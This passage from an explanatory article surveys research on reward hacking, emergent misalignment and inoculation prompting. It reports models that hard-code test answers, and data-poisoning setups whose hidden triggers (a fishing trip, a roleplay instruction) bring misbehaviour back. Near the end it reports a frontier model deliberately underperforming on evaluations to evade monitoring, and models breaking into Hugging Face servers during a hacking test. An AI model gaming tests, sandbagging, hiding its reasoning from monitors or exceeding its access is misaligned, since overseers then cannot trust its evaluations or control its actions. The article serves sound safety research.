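| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cues can be ordinary. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A developer whose training data includes a few exploitable tasks among many sound ones could have a similar problem, and wouldn't find it with standard tests. But these models learned from examples rather than rewards, and the table shows that enough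 ordinary chat can remove nearly all of the effect.

### Changing the instructions during training

What a model learns from a reward may depend on what the developer asked it to do. If the prompt asks for a working function, rewarding one that always returns 9 rewards the model for ignoring the request. If the prompt instead asks for code that passes only the given test, the same function does what the developer asked.

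Inoculation prompting uses this difference. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains the model on the same answers, and removes the request before people use the model. The training data then contains less evidence that the model should cheat when nobody has asked it to.

Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because the unwanted behaviour is less surprising after such an instruction, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. A simple calculation shows the idea. If we treat each answer as one option with its own logit, supervised training pushes up the logit of the example answer at a rate of

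1 − π(y)

where π(y) is the probability the model already gives that answer. If the model would write the cheating answer 1 percent of the time without the instruction and 60 percent of the time with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.40. It also acts on the model's behaviour under the instruction, although some of the change can carry over to other prompts.

Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on short Python problems whose example solutions all hard-coded the value that the visible test expected. They tried four instructions in the training prompts, including "Your code should only work on the provided test case". With two of them, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. They suggest that it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the incorrect examples. When half the examples were correct, the trained model did better than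 the original with all four instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and use was not enough by itself.

The method also worked in three other settings:

- In restaurant reviews where mentions of ambiance always went with high ratings, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost by relying on this pattern.
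- In mathematics problems where the user was always right, telling the model that the user was right made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later.
- In replies to Reddit posts, instructions to be rude during training usually led to less abusive replies without them.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well an instruction works. In the mathematics problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. In four of the five cases they checked, the correlation between this strength and later success was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the original Qwen-2 model did not follow any of the instructions, so the test could not rank them.

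Tan and colleagues found that a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the one from *School of Reward Hacks*. But the models still showed the narrow behaviour in the training data. A developer who uses this instruction may therefore end up with a model that cheats on tests but is otherwise well behaved. To reduce the cheating too, the instruction probably has to mention it, as those in the Python experiment did.

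The instruction's meaning matters as well as its presence. Tan and colleagues compared an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code with a very similar one that did not, and only the first reduced emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character called Alice always writes in capitals and one called Bob always writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on this knowledge worked only after the model had learned it.

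In Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. The model wrote its answers and trained on them with the same instruction in its prompt. Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude models.

Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, has a model write answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, then trains it on those answers as if it had written them under an instruction that permits misbehaviour. Suppose a model hard-codes 20 percent of its answers when told not to, and 60 percent when told that it may. If training simply imitates the answers written under the stricter instruction, it pushes the rate under the permissive instruction down from 60 percent towards 20. If the reward favours hard-coded answers, training will still reinforce some of them, but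 mainly under the permissive instruction.

A result from Anthropic suggests that changing the instruction afterwards may not always work. Anthropic rewrote the prompts of finished training runs to say that hacking was acceptable, then trained a model to imitate the runs. This did not prevent misalignment, especially when the model acted as an agent. Like recontextualization, which the experiment did not test, this method trains the model on answers it wrote under a different instruction.

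### Instructions that bring the behaviour back

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that the model may learn to misbehave whenever a prompt contains something like the training instruction. Wichers and colleagues found some evidence of this. Two of their six models became more likely to follow instructions to produce the unwanted behaviour, and one of the two also became more likely to follow other harmful instructions.

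Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts can have the same effect. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which some answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". A model trained without this instruction called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when someone asked its name in the format used for those answers. Of the ten models trained with it, seven did so at most 1 percent of the time. But when the instruction was present at test time, the rate was close to 100 percent. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the behaviour back in some models, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction.

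The effect depends on how the instruction is worded. When Dubiński and colleagues instead used an instruction about well-known people from the twentieth century, only prompts very close to it brought the behaviour back. They also cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment were the strongest triggers for it later. If this holds more widely, anyone who chooses the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour is also choosing the strongest trigger.

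These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, but the training methods differed. In most of the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the model learned from answers it had not written, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction, then trained it on them. With the same instruction present at test time, 11.6 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. The similar and opposite instructions no longer caused any misalignment.

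Including reasoning in the training data may help too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's wrong answers, the original instruction led to misaligned answers 18.4 percent of the time. The rate was 3.1 percent when the training data included the other model's reasoning, which explained that the user wanted wrong answers. But it was also lower, at 6.3 percent, when the researchers generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, so most of the improvement came from some other difference in the data, such as the format.

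Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that models associate evil less strongly with reward hacking than with insecure code or a Nazi persona, which would make reward hacking easier to inoculate against. But Anthropic's 75 to 90 percent reduction comes from tests without the training instruction, so it doesn't measure how the model behaves when a user writes something similar, as people sometimes do when they ask a coding assistant just to make the tests pass.

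Work from later in 2026 found the same weakness in other versions of the method. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training instructions used an invented word for a setting where misbehaviour was expected. Adding the ordinary word "quarantine" to the test prompt raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others. "Sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects. Even an instruction that negated the training instruction often brought the misbehaviour back.

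*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help explain why such different prompts can act as triggers. The prompts that most strongly brought back a suppressed behaviour put the network into an internal state close to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. Developers might use it to search for triggers they wouldn't think of themselves. But the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

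Other researchers have tried to make the triggers narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation instruction only to training examples that contain the unwanted behaviour. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the instruction, so the model sees good behaviour after prompts that might otherwise become triggers. This method requires the developer to know which examples are clean, which is hard if the grader can't distinguish them from the rest.

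*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes replacing instructions with adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer can remove after training, partly because a model with safety training may refuse to follow such instructions. In its experiments on emergent misalignment, the instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour before training, so there was little reason to expect them to inoculate well. The researchers wrote ten versions of one instruction and found that asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

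### Frontier models in the second half of 2026

Developers' own tests of recent models show some improvement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of more serious misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

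OpenAI also measures how often a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it, which the company calls metagaming. If the model then acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation is supposed to measure, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. The company can count metagaming only when the model writes it down, and GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. A fall in written metagaming would therefore be weaker evidence of good behaviour in Astra than in Sol. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

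In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in alone does not show that training rewards caused their behaviour. To find out, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one with faulty graders and one with repaired graders, and give both the same test.
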